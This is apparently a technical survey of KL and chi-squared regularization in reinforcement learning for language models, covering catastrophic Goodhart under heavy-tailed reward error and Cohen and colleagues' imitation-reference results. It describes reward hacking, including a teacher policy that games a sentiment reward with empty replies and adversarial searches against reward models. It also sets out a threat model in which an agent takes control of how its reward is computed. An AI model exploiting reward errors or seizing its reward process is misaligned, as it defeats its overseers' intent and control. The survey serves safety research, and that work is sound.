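The upper tail of a reward distribution is the probability P(U > t) that the reward U exceeds a high threshold t. The tail is heavy if, for every positive s,

> e^(st) · P(U > t) → ∞ as t → ∞

A heavy tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. A power law such as t⁻³ is heavy, while the normal and exponential distributions have light tails. In *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025), 10,000 draws from a normal distribution span a range of less than 10, while 10,000 draws from a heavy-tailed Lomax distribution include values around 400.

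Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. If V is light-tailed and X is heavy-tailed under the reference, then U is heavy-tailed. The KL-penalized objective then has no best policy, because Z, the normalizing sum in the formula for π*, is infinite at every β.

### How a tiny divergence buys a large reward

Their Theorem 1 says that, starting from any heavy-tailed distribution, some other distribution has a mean as high as you like and a KL divergence as small as you like. The proof constructs it:

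1. Pick a threshold t and a constant c.
2. Raise the total probability of rewards above t to c/t, keeping their relative proportions.
3. Scale all other rewards down by a common factor.

If the policy gives rewards above t a total probability of c/t, they contribute at least (c/t) · t = c to the mean, however large t is. The divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/P(U > t)). For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t rises.

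Take a proxy reward with P(U > t) = t⁻³ for t of at least 1. Its mean is 1.5, and rewards above any threshold t average 1.5t. With c = 10:

| Threshold t | Probability above t, reference | Probability above t, policy | Rise in mean reward | KL, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻² | 15 | 0.15 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁵ | 15 | 0.00029 |
| 10⁹ | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻⁸ | 15 | 0.0000004 |

In the middle row, a penalty weight of β = 0.05 subtracts about 0.000014 points from a gain of 15. The penalty would outweigh the gain only at a β above 50,000, and even then the policy in the bottom row would still have a net gain. With a higher β, a policy can still gain more than it is penalized by exploiting errors further into the tail. If the policy's probability of exceeding t is t^(−0.8) instead of 10/t, the mean grows past 15 without limit as t rises, and the divergence still goes to zero.

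The policy in the middle row behaves like the reference 99,999 times out of 100,000. If the true reward is light-tailed, the policy's average true reward therefore stays close to the reference's, even though its proxy score is huge. Kwa's team call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reserves "catastrophic" for a worse outcome, in which the true reward falls without limit.

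Theorem 3 extends the construction to language models, using the facts that generating a token only appends it to the text and that the reward depends only on the finished text. The construction multiplies the probability of every response scoring above t by one factor and that of every other response by another. The proportions within each group do not change, so the KL between whole responses is the one in the table. A policy that gives each next token its conditional probability under the reweighted distribution, given the text so far, produces exactly that distribution.

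### Why light tails behave differently

With a light-tailed reward, a bounded KL divergence allows only a bounded rise in the mean reward (Theorem 2). Raising the mean by 15 again requires at least 12.2 nats if the reward has an exponential distribution with standard deviation 1, and at least 112.5 nats if it has a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. With the t⁻³ tail, an arbitrarily small divergence is enough.

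Theorem 4 gives the favourable case. If the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's average true reward grows without limit as β goes to zero. The reason is that exp((V + X)/β) equals exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). Under independence, the optimal policy shifts the true reward exactly as it would if there were no error. The error wastes part of the divergence but does not lower quality. If V and X are normal with equal variances, half of the gain in proxy reward is real. (The limit only makes sense for tails lighter than every exponential. If the tail is itself exponential, Z becomes infinite once β is small enough.)

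The same contrast appears without a KL penalty. Suppose a developer accepts only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, and keeps raising the threshold. Kwa and colleagues show that if the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of the accepted responses returns to its starting value. If the error is independent and very light-tailed, that average grows without limit.

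### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

The same team tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 responses sampled from Llama 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores on the Llama responses. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with a heavier tail than a normal distribution and one outlier. The Llama responses matter more because the theorems concern rewards under the reference policy, and developers don't use random text as a reference.

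Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the team also ran an adversarial search for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of about −0.33 for ordinary responses, and had a log-probability of −1,340 under Llama. A policy that produces it 1% of the time and otherwise copies the reference has a divergence of 13.35 nats and gains about 0.026 points of reward. At β = 0.05 the penalty is 0.67, which exceeds the gain. The sequence would need to score about 67 points above average for the gain to match the penalty. With the same divergence, a policy could instead produce only the highest-scoring one in 630,000 of the reference's responses. If scores are normally distributed, those responses average almost five standard deviations above the mean.

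The KL divergence needed to produce a single high-scoring string overstates the KL divergence needed to get a high score, since many other strings may score just as high. But a search that raises the score by less than three points gives no sign of a heavy tail. The search could not rule one out either, because it covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 mostly agree:

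- Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, drew 5,000 samples from each of two partial solutions to a competition problem. The bulk of the scores was irregular, but the upper tail followed a normal curve.
- *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) reports that scores for a single prompt form a mixture of two normal distributions, with three different reward models.
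- *BEACON* (2025) also finds roughly normal scores, and its occasional outliers are unusually low scores, which a policy has no incentive to seek.

"Heavy-tailed" can mean something else when rewards have an upper limit. In *Best-of-Tails* (2026), rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a heavier tail means that more responses score close to 1. Heavy tails in this sense would not be evidence for the unlimited rewards in Theorem 1.

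Samples of this size can detect a tail like t⁻³, because the largest of 16,000 draws would typically be around 25, nearly thirty standard deviations above the mean. But if the reference produces an exploit once in a million responses, a sample of 16,000 has a 98% chance of missing it. The evidence therefore counts against tails that are heavy from the start, but does little to rule out a rare kind of response with an enormous score.

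### How likely is the failure?

A limit on the reward rules out the construction. A checking program that returns 0 or 1 cannot have a heavy tail, and strictly speaking neither can any reward model with a limited input length, because it has only finitely many possible inputs. In practice, the size of the limit matters. If the t⁻³ reward is capped at 1,000, the reference policy reaches the cap once in a billion responses. A policy that reaches it every time can do so with a KL divergence of 20.7 nats from the reference. At β = 0.05, that is a penalty of about one point for a gain of almost 1,000. The cap makes the optimum finite, but the penalty would hold the policy back here only if the cap were within about a point of ordinary rewards.

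Clipping can introduce its own errors. Kwa et al. give the example of a stock-trading agent. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and an agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

Independence is a harder assumption to defend than light tails. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true reward is normal with standard deviation 1. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error has light tails and averages zero at every level of true reward. Yet the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive errors, so selecting more strongly on the proxy never raises the average true reward above about 1.

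Real reward models show a similar dependence. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) scored 10,000 responses per problem with six reward models. Correct answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers usually had more variable ones. Both were true in 71% of cases. If scores are normally distributed, this combination makes best-of-n improve at first and then fail, because as n grows, the highest-scoring response is eventually a wrong answer.

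The optimal KL-penalized policy has the same weakness. If scores in both groups are normal, it multiplies the reference's odds of a correct answer by

> exp( (difference in means)/β − (difference in variances)/(2β²) )

On grade-school mathematics, one of the six reward models gave correct answers a mean score of −2.8 (variance 0.49) and wrong answers a mean score of −4 (variance 1.4). With these scores, β = 0.76 raises the odds of a correct answer 2.2 times, β = 0.38 leaves them unchanged, and β = 0.3 cuts them to about a third. Overoptimization occurs here even though all the tails are light, which offers a simpler explanation than heavy tails for the curves that Gao and colleagues measured.

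The practical damage was limited in these experiments. With one Skywork reward model, overall best-of-n accuracy rose from 33% to 39% as n went from 32 to 8,192, but on the problems where the reward model favoured wrong answers at large n, accuracy fell from 16% to 5%.

Theorem 1 shows that bad policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Among 128,000 responses sampled from the t⁻³ reference, the highest reward would typically be about 50. The chance that any of them has a reward above a million is about one in eight trillion. Training could still move gradually towards such extreme rewards if moderately overrated responses lead to ones that are more overrated.

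Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested whether training exploits heavy tails once they are present. Open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they made the tails heavier by raising the absolute value of each score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a KL penalty at β = 1 and used a stronger reward model as the judge. As divergence from the reference policy grew, the proxy reward generally kept rising, while the judge's score rose and then collapsed. The transformation preserves the ranking of responses, so it adds no new mistakes about which response is better, but it changes the scale of the scores. At the eighth power, for example, a score of 3 becomes 6,561. Unless the training algorithm's normalization removes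 that change, part of the collapse could come from a KL penalty that is too small for the new scale.

A second experiment left the scores unmodified and trained a policy to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The reward model received the policy's raw token IDs without the prompt, which allowed nonsense to score highly. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and the judge's score again rose and then fell. This shows that optimization can find extreme scores that ordinary sampling misses. It is weaker evidence for Theorem 1, which requires a heavy tail under the reference policy, before training.

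Commenters on an early version of the argument objected that developers would see an enormous reward as an outlier in their logs, because training reinforces only sampled responses. For example, a policy that exceeds a million points once in 100,000 responses has a 72% chance of doing so at least once in 128,000. If the exploit instead scores a billion points, that chance falls to about 0.1%, but the behaviour is also much harder to learn. The objection is weaker for a future model that works out how its reward is computed and produces an extreme response it never tried in training. It also depends on someone checking the logs and recognizing that the extreme score is wrong, which is harder when the reward is something like profit and genuine outliers occur.

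## References that are learned imitations of a trusted policy

So far we have assumed that the reference policy is trustworthy, and the failures have come from the reward or from how software computes the penalty. But a language model's reference is a network trained to predict what people write, so the KL penalty keeps the policy close to a prediction of people rather than to what people would do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) find in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the penalty gives very little protection when the reference is an ideal imitator. The robot references described earlier failed because they were falsely certain, whereas this reference is uncertain for good reason and the policy exploits that uncertainty.

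### Close to the reference, infinitely far from the people

Three policies are now involved: the trained policy, the reference, and the trusted policy that the reference imitates. By the paper's Proposition 1, the trained and trusted policies can both be as close to the reference as you like while the KL from the trained policy to the trusted one is infinite.

A coin is enough to prove it. Suppose the trusted policy always shows tails. The reference shows heads 1% of the time, and the trained policy copies the reference exactly. Then:

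- KL(policy ‖ reference) is zero.
- KL(trusted ‖ reference) is −log 0.99, or 0.010 nats.
- KL(policy ‖ trusted) contains the term 0.01 × log(0.01/0), which is infinite.

Both of the small divergences are below any chosen ε if the probability of heads is ε/2, or one half when ε is above 1. This follows because −log(1 − x) is at most 2x for x between 0 and one half.

The infinity depends on an exact zero, but the problem does not. Splitting the logarithm of the probability ratio into two parts gives

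> KL(π ‖ π_trust) = KL(π ‖ π_ref) + average of log( π_ref(y) / π_trust(y) )

with the average taken over the policy's own responses. Training penalises only the first term on the right. The second grows whenever the policy moves to responses that the reference overrates. Suppose trusted people would do something once in a trillion times and the reference gives it 1%. A policy that always does it has a KL of 4.6 nats from the reference and 27.6 nats from the people. At β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.23 points when it should be 1.38, so a gain of one point outweighs the penalty that training applies but not the one its designers had in mind.

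Imitation training does little to prevent such overrating, because it minimises the forward KL, KL(trusted ‖ reference). *A Recipe for Physical Action Model Training* (2026) states the underlying identity, that the average of −log π_ref over the expert's actions equals the entropy of those actions, which is fixed, plus KL(expert ‖ imitator). If the imitator gives a probability of 0.0001 to something people never do, forward KL rises by only 0.0001 nats, yet a policy could then make that behaviour certain with a KL divergence of 9.2 nats from the reference. The average also covers only situations the expert encountered, and reinforcement learning can lead the policy into others.

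More demonstrations don't guarantee that KL(learner ‖ demonstrator) is finite. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) constructs a task with two possible answers where, for any number of demonstrations, some distribution of questions makes the worst-case expected KL(learner ‖ demonstrator) infinite for every learner. On a question that no demonstration covered, the demonstrator might always give one answer, and the learner cannot know which. Giving each answer probability one half keeps KL(demonstrator ‖ learner) at or below 0.69 nats, but it puts half the probability on an answer the demonstrator may never give.

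### What a Bayesian imitator cannot rule out

Theorem 1 applies this to an idealised learner, a Bayesian imitator. It starts with a weighted list of candidate programs, each of which gives probabilities for people's next action in any situation. After observing each action, the imitator multiplies each program's weight by the probability that program gave to the action, then rescales the weights to add up to one. Its prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions. Cohen and colleagues use Solomonoff induction, the version whose list contains every possible program. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more.

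Suppose trusted people have been acting for a long time, and then an event E happens for the first time. Each program on the list has a twin with one extra instruction, which is that once E has happened, it should search for actions that achieve nearly the highest possible reward and take them. The twin is longer by the Δ bits needed to describe E, the reward function, the search procedure, and the target at which the search stops. Its starting weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.

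Until E happens, program and twin make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change the ratio between them. When E does happen, all the twins together still hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The imitator must then give every sequence of later actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-maximising policy gives it. The log-ratio between the two is at most Δ · log 2 for every sequence, and so is its average:

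> KL(reward-maximising policy ‖ Bayesian imitator) ≤ Δ · log 2 ≈ 0.69 Δ nats

(The printed theorem divides by log 2 where the proof multiplies by it, which makes the printed bound looser.) The bound does not depend on the trusted people's actual character. It holds even if they would never behave like the reward maximiser, because they have not yet had a chance to show what they do after E.

The bound also does not grow with the number of actions that follow, because the imitator soon predicts the new behaviour itself. Suppose the twins hold 2⁻³⁰ of the weight, and the other programs give each reward-maximising action a probability of one half. The first 30 such actions add 20.1 nats to the KL divergence. Each one doubles the twins' weight relative to the other programs, so after 30 actions the twins hold half the weight, and all later actions together add only another 0.7 nats.

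*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) argues that a model which collapses its reasoning to make its answers agree incurs a KL penalty that grows at least linearly with the length of the reasoning. The proof assumes that the model differs from the reference by some minimum amount at a constant fraction of the tokens. This assumption can fail if the reference adapts in context to the collapsed text and assigns higher probability to more text like it.

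Theorem 1 is more worrying when Δ is small. The paper describes the code for the search as small: a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. Even if the whole addition fitted into 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of text, the bound would be 693 nats. A budget of 20 nats for the agent's lifetime might well exclude the policy. An allowance of 0.01 nats per token would permit it after about 69,000 tokens, since a policy can copy the reference until E happens, leaving its allowance to accumulate. A loose lifetime budget would not prevent a takeover by the kind of agent that concerns Cohen and colleagues, which can permanently secure near-maximal reward only by taking control of how people compute the reward.

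Without the optimiser, the same imitator looks much less dangerous. If the twins hold 2⁻³⁰ of the weight, about one in a billion samples from the imitator follows one of them. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six published arguments that an advanced system trained only to imitate people would threaten humanity with extinction. Their position is compatible with Theorem 1, where the danger comes from a reward that pushes the policy toward the imitator's least likely predictions.

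### Why more data barely helps

A longer record of human behaviour leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, which raises Δ. But by Proposition 2, the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses events of the form "the history has reached length T". Some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, so there is always an easily described T that the history has not yet reached.

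The milestone could lie so far ahead that no real agent would reach it, which weakens the proposition as a practical warning. But nearer milestones are almost as simple to specify. The history's length always reaches the next power of two by the time it has doubled, and specifying which power takes roughly log₂ log₂ t bits after t steps. Going from a million steps of history to a trillion adds one bit, which raises the KL budget a developer could safely allow by 0.7 nats. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

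### A teacher that learned to say nothing

No one can run Solomonoff induction, so the team tested parts of the argument on a language model. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model without further tuning, played a student in a written conversation and also served as the reference for a second policy, the teacher. After each reply from the student, a small sentiment classifier scored the reply between 0 and 1, and the teacher received that score as reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

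The team first tried a fixed penalty per token. Once the teacher found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty became negligible by comparison, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the teacher from learning anything. They therefore built a hard limit on KL into the network. One output set the share of the remaining KL budget to use on the next token, and the software mixed the learned distribution with the reference's so that the token used that share. During training, the team gradually raised the limit to 10 nats per conversation in four runs and 20 nats in three. They discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its teacher earned much less reward than the others.

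The teachers drifted towards empty replies. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and the student tends to reply with nothing when the teacher does. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher used much of the budget early on to establish a pattern of empty replies. Mixtral itself then predicted more of them, so continuing the pattern added almost no KL. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewarded turns into the conversation. With 10 nats, the teacher did not have enough budget to change the spacing or make every reply empty, but it used most of what it had to move towards empty replies.

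GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. It usually preferred whichever policy had the smaller budget, with the untrained reference preferred most often of all:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Reference over 10-nat teacher | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Reference over 20-nat teacher | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat teacher over 20-nat teacher | 82.3% | 85.7% |

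A policy can stay within 10 nats of KL from its reference and still always do something that the reference does in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly responds to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the policy's KL from the people who produced the data is above 10 nats, although its KL from Mixtral is not. This is the gap from Proposition 1, but the team inferred it rather than measured it.

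They also retrained the teachers on 512-token conversations with the same total KL budget, which halved the KL available per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, whereas the teachers should have moved closer to the reference if KL per token determined their behaviour.

The experiment supports the claim that a policy can switch to a simple behaviour within a small KL budget and then continue it with little further KL divergence, but it does not test the rest of the theorem. Silence is simple, but not because it maximises reward, as the team acknowledges, and the conversations contained no unprecedented event. Language models tend to continue whatever pattern they read, which could produce the same transcripts without anything resembling Bayesian caution about new situations. The experiment also had no comparison run with a better reference,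 so the results cannot separate the effects of imperfect imitation from those of a poor reward. Even a teacher held within 10 nats of real teachers might have found some other way to exploit a sentiment score.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues proved that limiting total variation does worse than limiting KL even when the reference is the trusted policy itself, so they keep KL and change the reference. Their new reference is an imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). It starts from the same weighted list of programs as the Bayesian imitator but considers only the leading ones. When programs are ranked by weight, a program is in the leading set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every program ranked above it. The new imitator assigns each action the lowest probability that any leading program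 gives it, whereas the Bayesian imitator takes an average.

If three equally weighted programs give an action probabilities of 5%, 1% and zero, averaging gives 2%, while the pessimistic imitator takes the minimum, which is zero. Unless the leading programs agree completely, these minimums add up to less than one across all actions. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the trusted person to choose the action.

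This restores the guarantee if the program that correctly describes the trusted people is in the leading set. The reference takes the minimum over that set, so its probability for every action is at or below the trusted policy's. In the equation above, log(π_ref/π_trust) is then never positive, so KL(policy ‖ reference) is at least as large as KL(policy ‖ trusted). A budget of 10 nats from the reference therefore keeps the policy within 10 nats of the people. If they would never take an action, its probability under the reference is exactly zero and the penalty for taking it is infinite, as the designers want.

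The correct program stays in the leading set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. For 99% confidence, α must be at most a hundredth of w. A smaller α admits more programs to the set and lowers the minimum, so the imitator queries the demonstrator more often.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the probability of asking falls toward zero, because the cubes of these probabilities, summed over all time, have a finite expected total. The bound on that total is enormous even in their toy example, where an assistant learns which restaurants a travel agent recommends to three fussy clients, choosing among about half a million candidate programs. With equal starting weights, the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. In practice, the assistant asked about 487 times in 32,768 steps, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client left in any of 20 runs. The theory is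 evidently far too pessimistic about how much asking a small problem requires, but this result is little evidence about large problems.

Language would be much harder. If the leading programs shared 99% of their probability at each token, the imitator would finish only 0.7% of 500-token responses without asking for help. A policy trained against the imitator that never asked would have a KL of at least 5 nats from it.

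The guarantee also needs the correct program to be on the list, and no computable model of a person is likely to be exactly right. Setting α requires an estimate of w, and the 2021 paper offers no general method for getting one. Above all, nobody knows how to approximate the pessimistic imitator at the scale of a language model, so Cohen and colleagues could not test their remedy. They suggest an ensemble of models as a possible step, but where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse it without a strong argument that the ensemble covers every serious hypothesis about the trusted people. Several networks trained on the same text could easily all miss the same hypothesis.

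### Later attempts and objections

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a sampling method that is the closest thing to a working approximation. The method picks one of several models at random and samples an output from it. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all the models' probabilities. After R rejections, it abstains. For any set of harmful outputs, the chance that the method produces one is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, and the developer doesn't have to know which models those are. With s = 1, the method uses the lowest probability that any model gives the output, as the pessimistic imitator does.

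The method needs only models that can compute the probability of an output, which makes it far more practical than a list of all programs. But harmless language models can overlap very little on long text, and Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap may shrink exponentially with length. Abstention should be rarer for yes-or-no decisions or short factual answers. Kalai and colleagues use the method to filter outputs and have not tried it as a reference for reinforcement learning.

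*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) drops the KL penalty but still has the agent defer to a trusted mentor. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes they could be as low as −L. Once it expects high rewards, it treats any new kind of situation as a possible disaster and hands control to the mentor. If L is at least a constant times 2^K, the agent is never the first to cause an event that takes K bits to describe. Each extra bit therefore doubles the required L, and the proved limit on how often the agent hands over control for safety grows in proportion to L. For a 40-bit event, that limit is above a trillion steps. The agent is also uncomputable and untested.

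*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) avoids the Bayesian machinery. Its agent asks the mentor for help when a situation is far from those it has asked about before, on the assumption that what it learned in one situation carries over to similar ones. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that in general an agent must either ask constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Under the 2025 paper's assumption, the agent's average shortfall against the mentor and its rate of asking both go to zero. However, the bound on the average shortfall shrinks much more slowly when situations have more dimensions. With ten dimensions, ignoring constants, it only halves in the first million steps.

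In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a LessWrong thread about the paper, one commenter raised a different objection, that the plan works until you want an AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. Another replied that where past rewards are a good guide to a new situation, past behaviour probably is too. The first answered that rewards carry over further, because a person can recognise that malaria has been cured without being able to imagine taking the steps that cured it. Cohen and colleagues partly concede the point. They expect the remedy to allow "decently-superhuman performance" but say it could limit anything beyond that. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent has the same weakness, because it treats good and bad surprises alike.

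The thread also contains a proposal to apply the KL penalty at several scales, so that a summary of what the policy did has to look normal, as well as each token. This addresses a suspicion in another thread, *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, that the penalty keeps sentences natural but hardly constrains long-term plans. The KL between summaries cannot exceed the KL between the full texts, so a second penalty against the same reference would penalize more heavily a divergence that the first already includes. It would detect something new only if the reference for summaries imitated people better than the reference for tokens does.

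## Chi-squared penalties

Cohen and colleagues kept KL and looked for a better reference. The opposite repair keeps the reference and replaces KL with a divergence that charges more for rare behaviour. The chi-squared divergence is the average squared deviation of the probability ratio from 1, taken over the reference's responses:

> χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π_ref(y) · ( π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1 )²

Multiplying out the square gives a simpler form, which is the average probability ratio over the policy's own responses, minus 1. KL averages the logarithm of that ratio over the same responses, so the missing logarithm accounts for the whole difference. In the earlier example, where training raises one response to 1% and scales the others down evenly:

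| Reference probability q | KL, nats | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.036 | 0.98 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.082 | 100 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.151 | 100,000 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.220 | 100 million |
| 0 | infinite | infinite |

A rare response with probability p under the policy and q under the reference contributes p²/q to chi-squared, so small amounts of new behaviour add little to the penalty. For the same p, making the response ten times rarer under the reference multiplies this contribution by ten but barely changes KL. If the reference probability is one in a million, a chi-squared of 1 lets the policy raise it to one in a thousand, while a KL of 1 nat lets it reach 9.5%.

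For small changes to common responses, KL is close to half of chi-squared, so the choice between them hardly matters. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) similarly concludes that, although KL's guarantees are strictly worse in the worst case, the gap between the two divergences is small when the policies under consideration cannot move far from the reference.

### A limit on how far any average can move

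Chi-squared owes its appeal to a short inequality. Let m be the mean of a reward R under the reference. Then

> change in mean reward = average over the reference of (ratio − 1) · (R − m)

Subtracting m is harmless because ratio − 1 averages to zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares, which gives

> |change in mean reward| ≤ √( variance of R under the reference × χ² )

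R can be the proxy reward, the true reward or the error between them. If the true reward has a variance of 1 under the reference, a policy with a chi-squared divergence of 4 from the reference has an expected true reward at most 2 below the reference's, however inaccurate the reward model is.

A policy could raise the t⁻³ reward by 15 points with almost no KL divergence from the reference. The reward's variance is 0.75, so the same gain requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 225/0.75 = 300, however rare the responses that supply it. The construction that raises the probability of rewards above t to 10/t has a chi-squared divergence of about 100t, which grows as the gain moves further into the tail and reaches 100 million at t = 1 million. The smallest chi-squared divergence that allows a gain of 15 is about 665, and the policy that achieves it uses only rewards above 5.5, which occur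 once in 166 responses under the reference. With a KL penalty, this reward had no best policy at any β. With a penalty of β times half the chi-squared divergence and β = 0.05, the best policy exists and gains about 8 points.

All of this requires the reward U to have finite variance under the reference policy. If P(U > t) = t^(−1.5), the mean is 3 and the variance is infinite. A policy that gives rewards above t a total probability of 5/t raises the expected reward by about 15 points, and its chi-squared is about 25/√t. This is 0.025 when t is a million and goes to zero as t rises, so the chi-squared penalty fails here as the KL penalty did with the t⁻³ reward.

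A reward with an upper limit always has a finite variance, but the developer may not know how large that variance is. If the reference policy produces an exploit once in a million responses and the exploit scores 10,000 points, it adds 100 to the variance, yet a sample of 16,000 responses would very probably miss it. At β = 0.05, the best policy under a chi-squared penalty would produce that exploit in 20% of its responses.

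### Chi-squared preference optimization

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2025) turns the inequality into a training method for language models. The paper studies offline alignment, where the only data are a fixed set of comparisons between responses that the reference policy generated. A reward model fitted to those comparisons can be accurate on the reference policy's typical responses but very wrong on others.

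Their measure of this risk is coverage, the average probability ratio under the policy, which equals 1 + χ². A policy that always gives one response has a coverage of 1/q. Suppose the reward model's mean squared error over the reference's responses is ε². Cauchy–Schwarz then bounds its average error over the policy's responses:

> average error under the policy ≤ √( (1 + χ²) · ε² )

This bound is proportional to the square root of coverage. Suppose the reward model is right everywhere except on one response, which has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference and which it overrates by 100 points. Its root-mean-square error under the reference is only 0.1. Under a policy that gives that response 1% of the time, its average error is 1 point, almost exactly the bound. The policy's KL from the reference is only 0.082 nats, which would not reveal the problem.

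A penalty proportional to chi-squared can therefore substitute for the error that the designers cannot observe. Since √(Cε²) is at most βC/2 + ε²/(2β), where C is the coverage, the penalty offsets the part of the error that grows as the policy moves away from the reference, and the rest is fixed. Huang's team prove that the number of comparisons needed to match a given policy then depends on the coverage of that policy alone, whereas for methods that use only KL it depends on the worst coverage among all policies the network could represent.

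Their algorithm, χPO, changes one line of direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO starts from the formula for the best KL-penalised policy, which expresses each response's reward as β log z plus a constant, where z is the probability ratio. It then adjusts the policy until the rewards implied by this formula explain people's choices. χPO replaces the formula:

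> DPO: reward = β · log z + constant
>
> χPO: reward = β · (z + log z) + constant

χPO computes a response's implied reward from z + log z instead of log z, where z is the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. When z is 100, log z is 4.6 and z + log z is 104.6, so making a response a hundred times likelier than it is under the reference policy requires a far larger implied reward under χPO. The two formulas nearly agree when z is well below 1. χPO also clips the difference between the two implied rewards in each comparison.

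The new formula corresponds to a penalty of β times the sum of KL and half the chi-squared divergence. Only the chi-squared term provides the theoretical protection, but the derivation fails without some KL. Under a pure chi-squared penalty, the best policy gives probability zero to every response that scores more than β below the reference's average. Responses just below that cutoff and far below it all get zero, so their rewards can't be recovered from the policy. The logarithm prevents this because it goes to minus infinity as z goes to zero. Any positive weight on KL, up to the full β, gives the same guarantees.

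### How much tighter is the cap?

If rewards range from 0 to R, the best policy under the mixed penalty can increase a response's probability over the reference policy by a factor of at most about 1 + R/β. Under KL alone, the limit is on the order of exp(R/β). At R = 1 and β = 0.05, those limits are roughly 21 and 485 million.

At that β, the best KL-penalised policy in the earlier example gave 99.8% of the probability to a high-scoring one-in-a-million response. Under the mixed penalty, it gets about 0.002%.

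That comparison overstates the advantage of chi-squared, because its penalty is much stronger at the same β. The cap applies to good responses too. At β = 0.05, a correct answer that the reference gives 1% of the time rises to only 18% under the mixed penalty. A fairer test is to tune each penalty until that answer reaches 99%, which takes a β of 0.109 for KL and 0.0092 for the mixture. With those settings, on another prompt where the only high-scoring response is a one-in-a-million exploit, the policy produces the exploit 0.97% of the time under KL and 0.01% under the mixture. Chi-squared still separates uncommon behaviour from extremely rare behaviour better, but by a factor of about 90 here rather than the 50,000 at equal β.

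Huang and colleagues construct an example with four responses to show that changing β cannot fix the KL penalty's failure. The reference policy gives a safe response, which scores 0.5, half of the time. Two other responses each have probability 1/(2n), and one scores 1 while the other scores 0. The fourth response is useless and has the remaining probability. The learner has n comparisons to work out which rare response scores 1.

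With n = 1,000, there is a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. Suppose the reward model is then wrong. At β = 0.05, the KL-penalised policy gives the bad response 95.7% of the time, while χPO gives it 0.5% of the time and the safe response nearly always. The best β for KL here is about 0.15, which leaves the policy 0.03 points below one that always gives the safe response. χPO at β = 0.05 is 0.003 points below.

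The example depends on the reward model guessing wrong. If it guesses right half of the time, both policies average about 0.5 at β = 0.05, since the KL policy gains as much from a right guess as it loses from a wrong one. The chi-squared penalty here protects against the damage from a wrong guess. A developer worried about catastrophic behaviour has good reason to want that protection, but it won't necessarily make the average model better.

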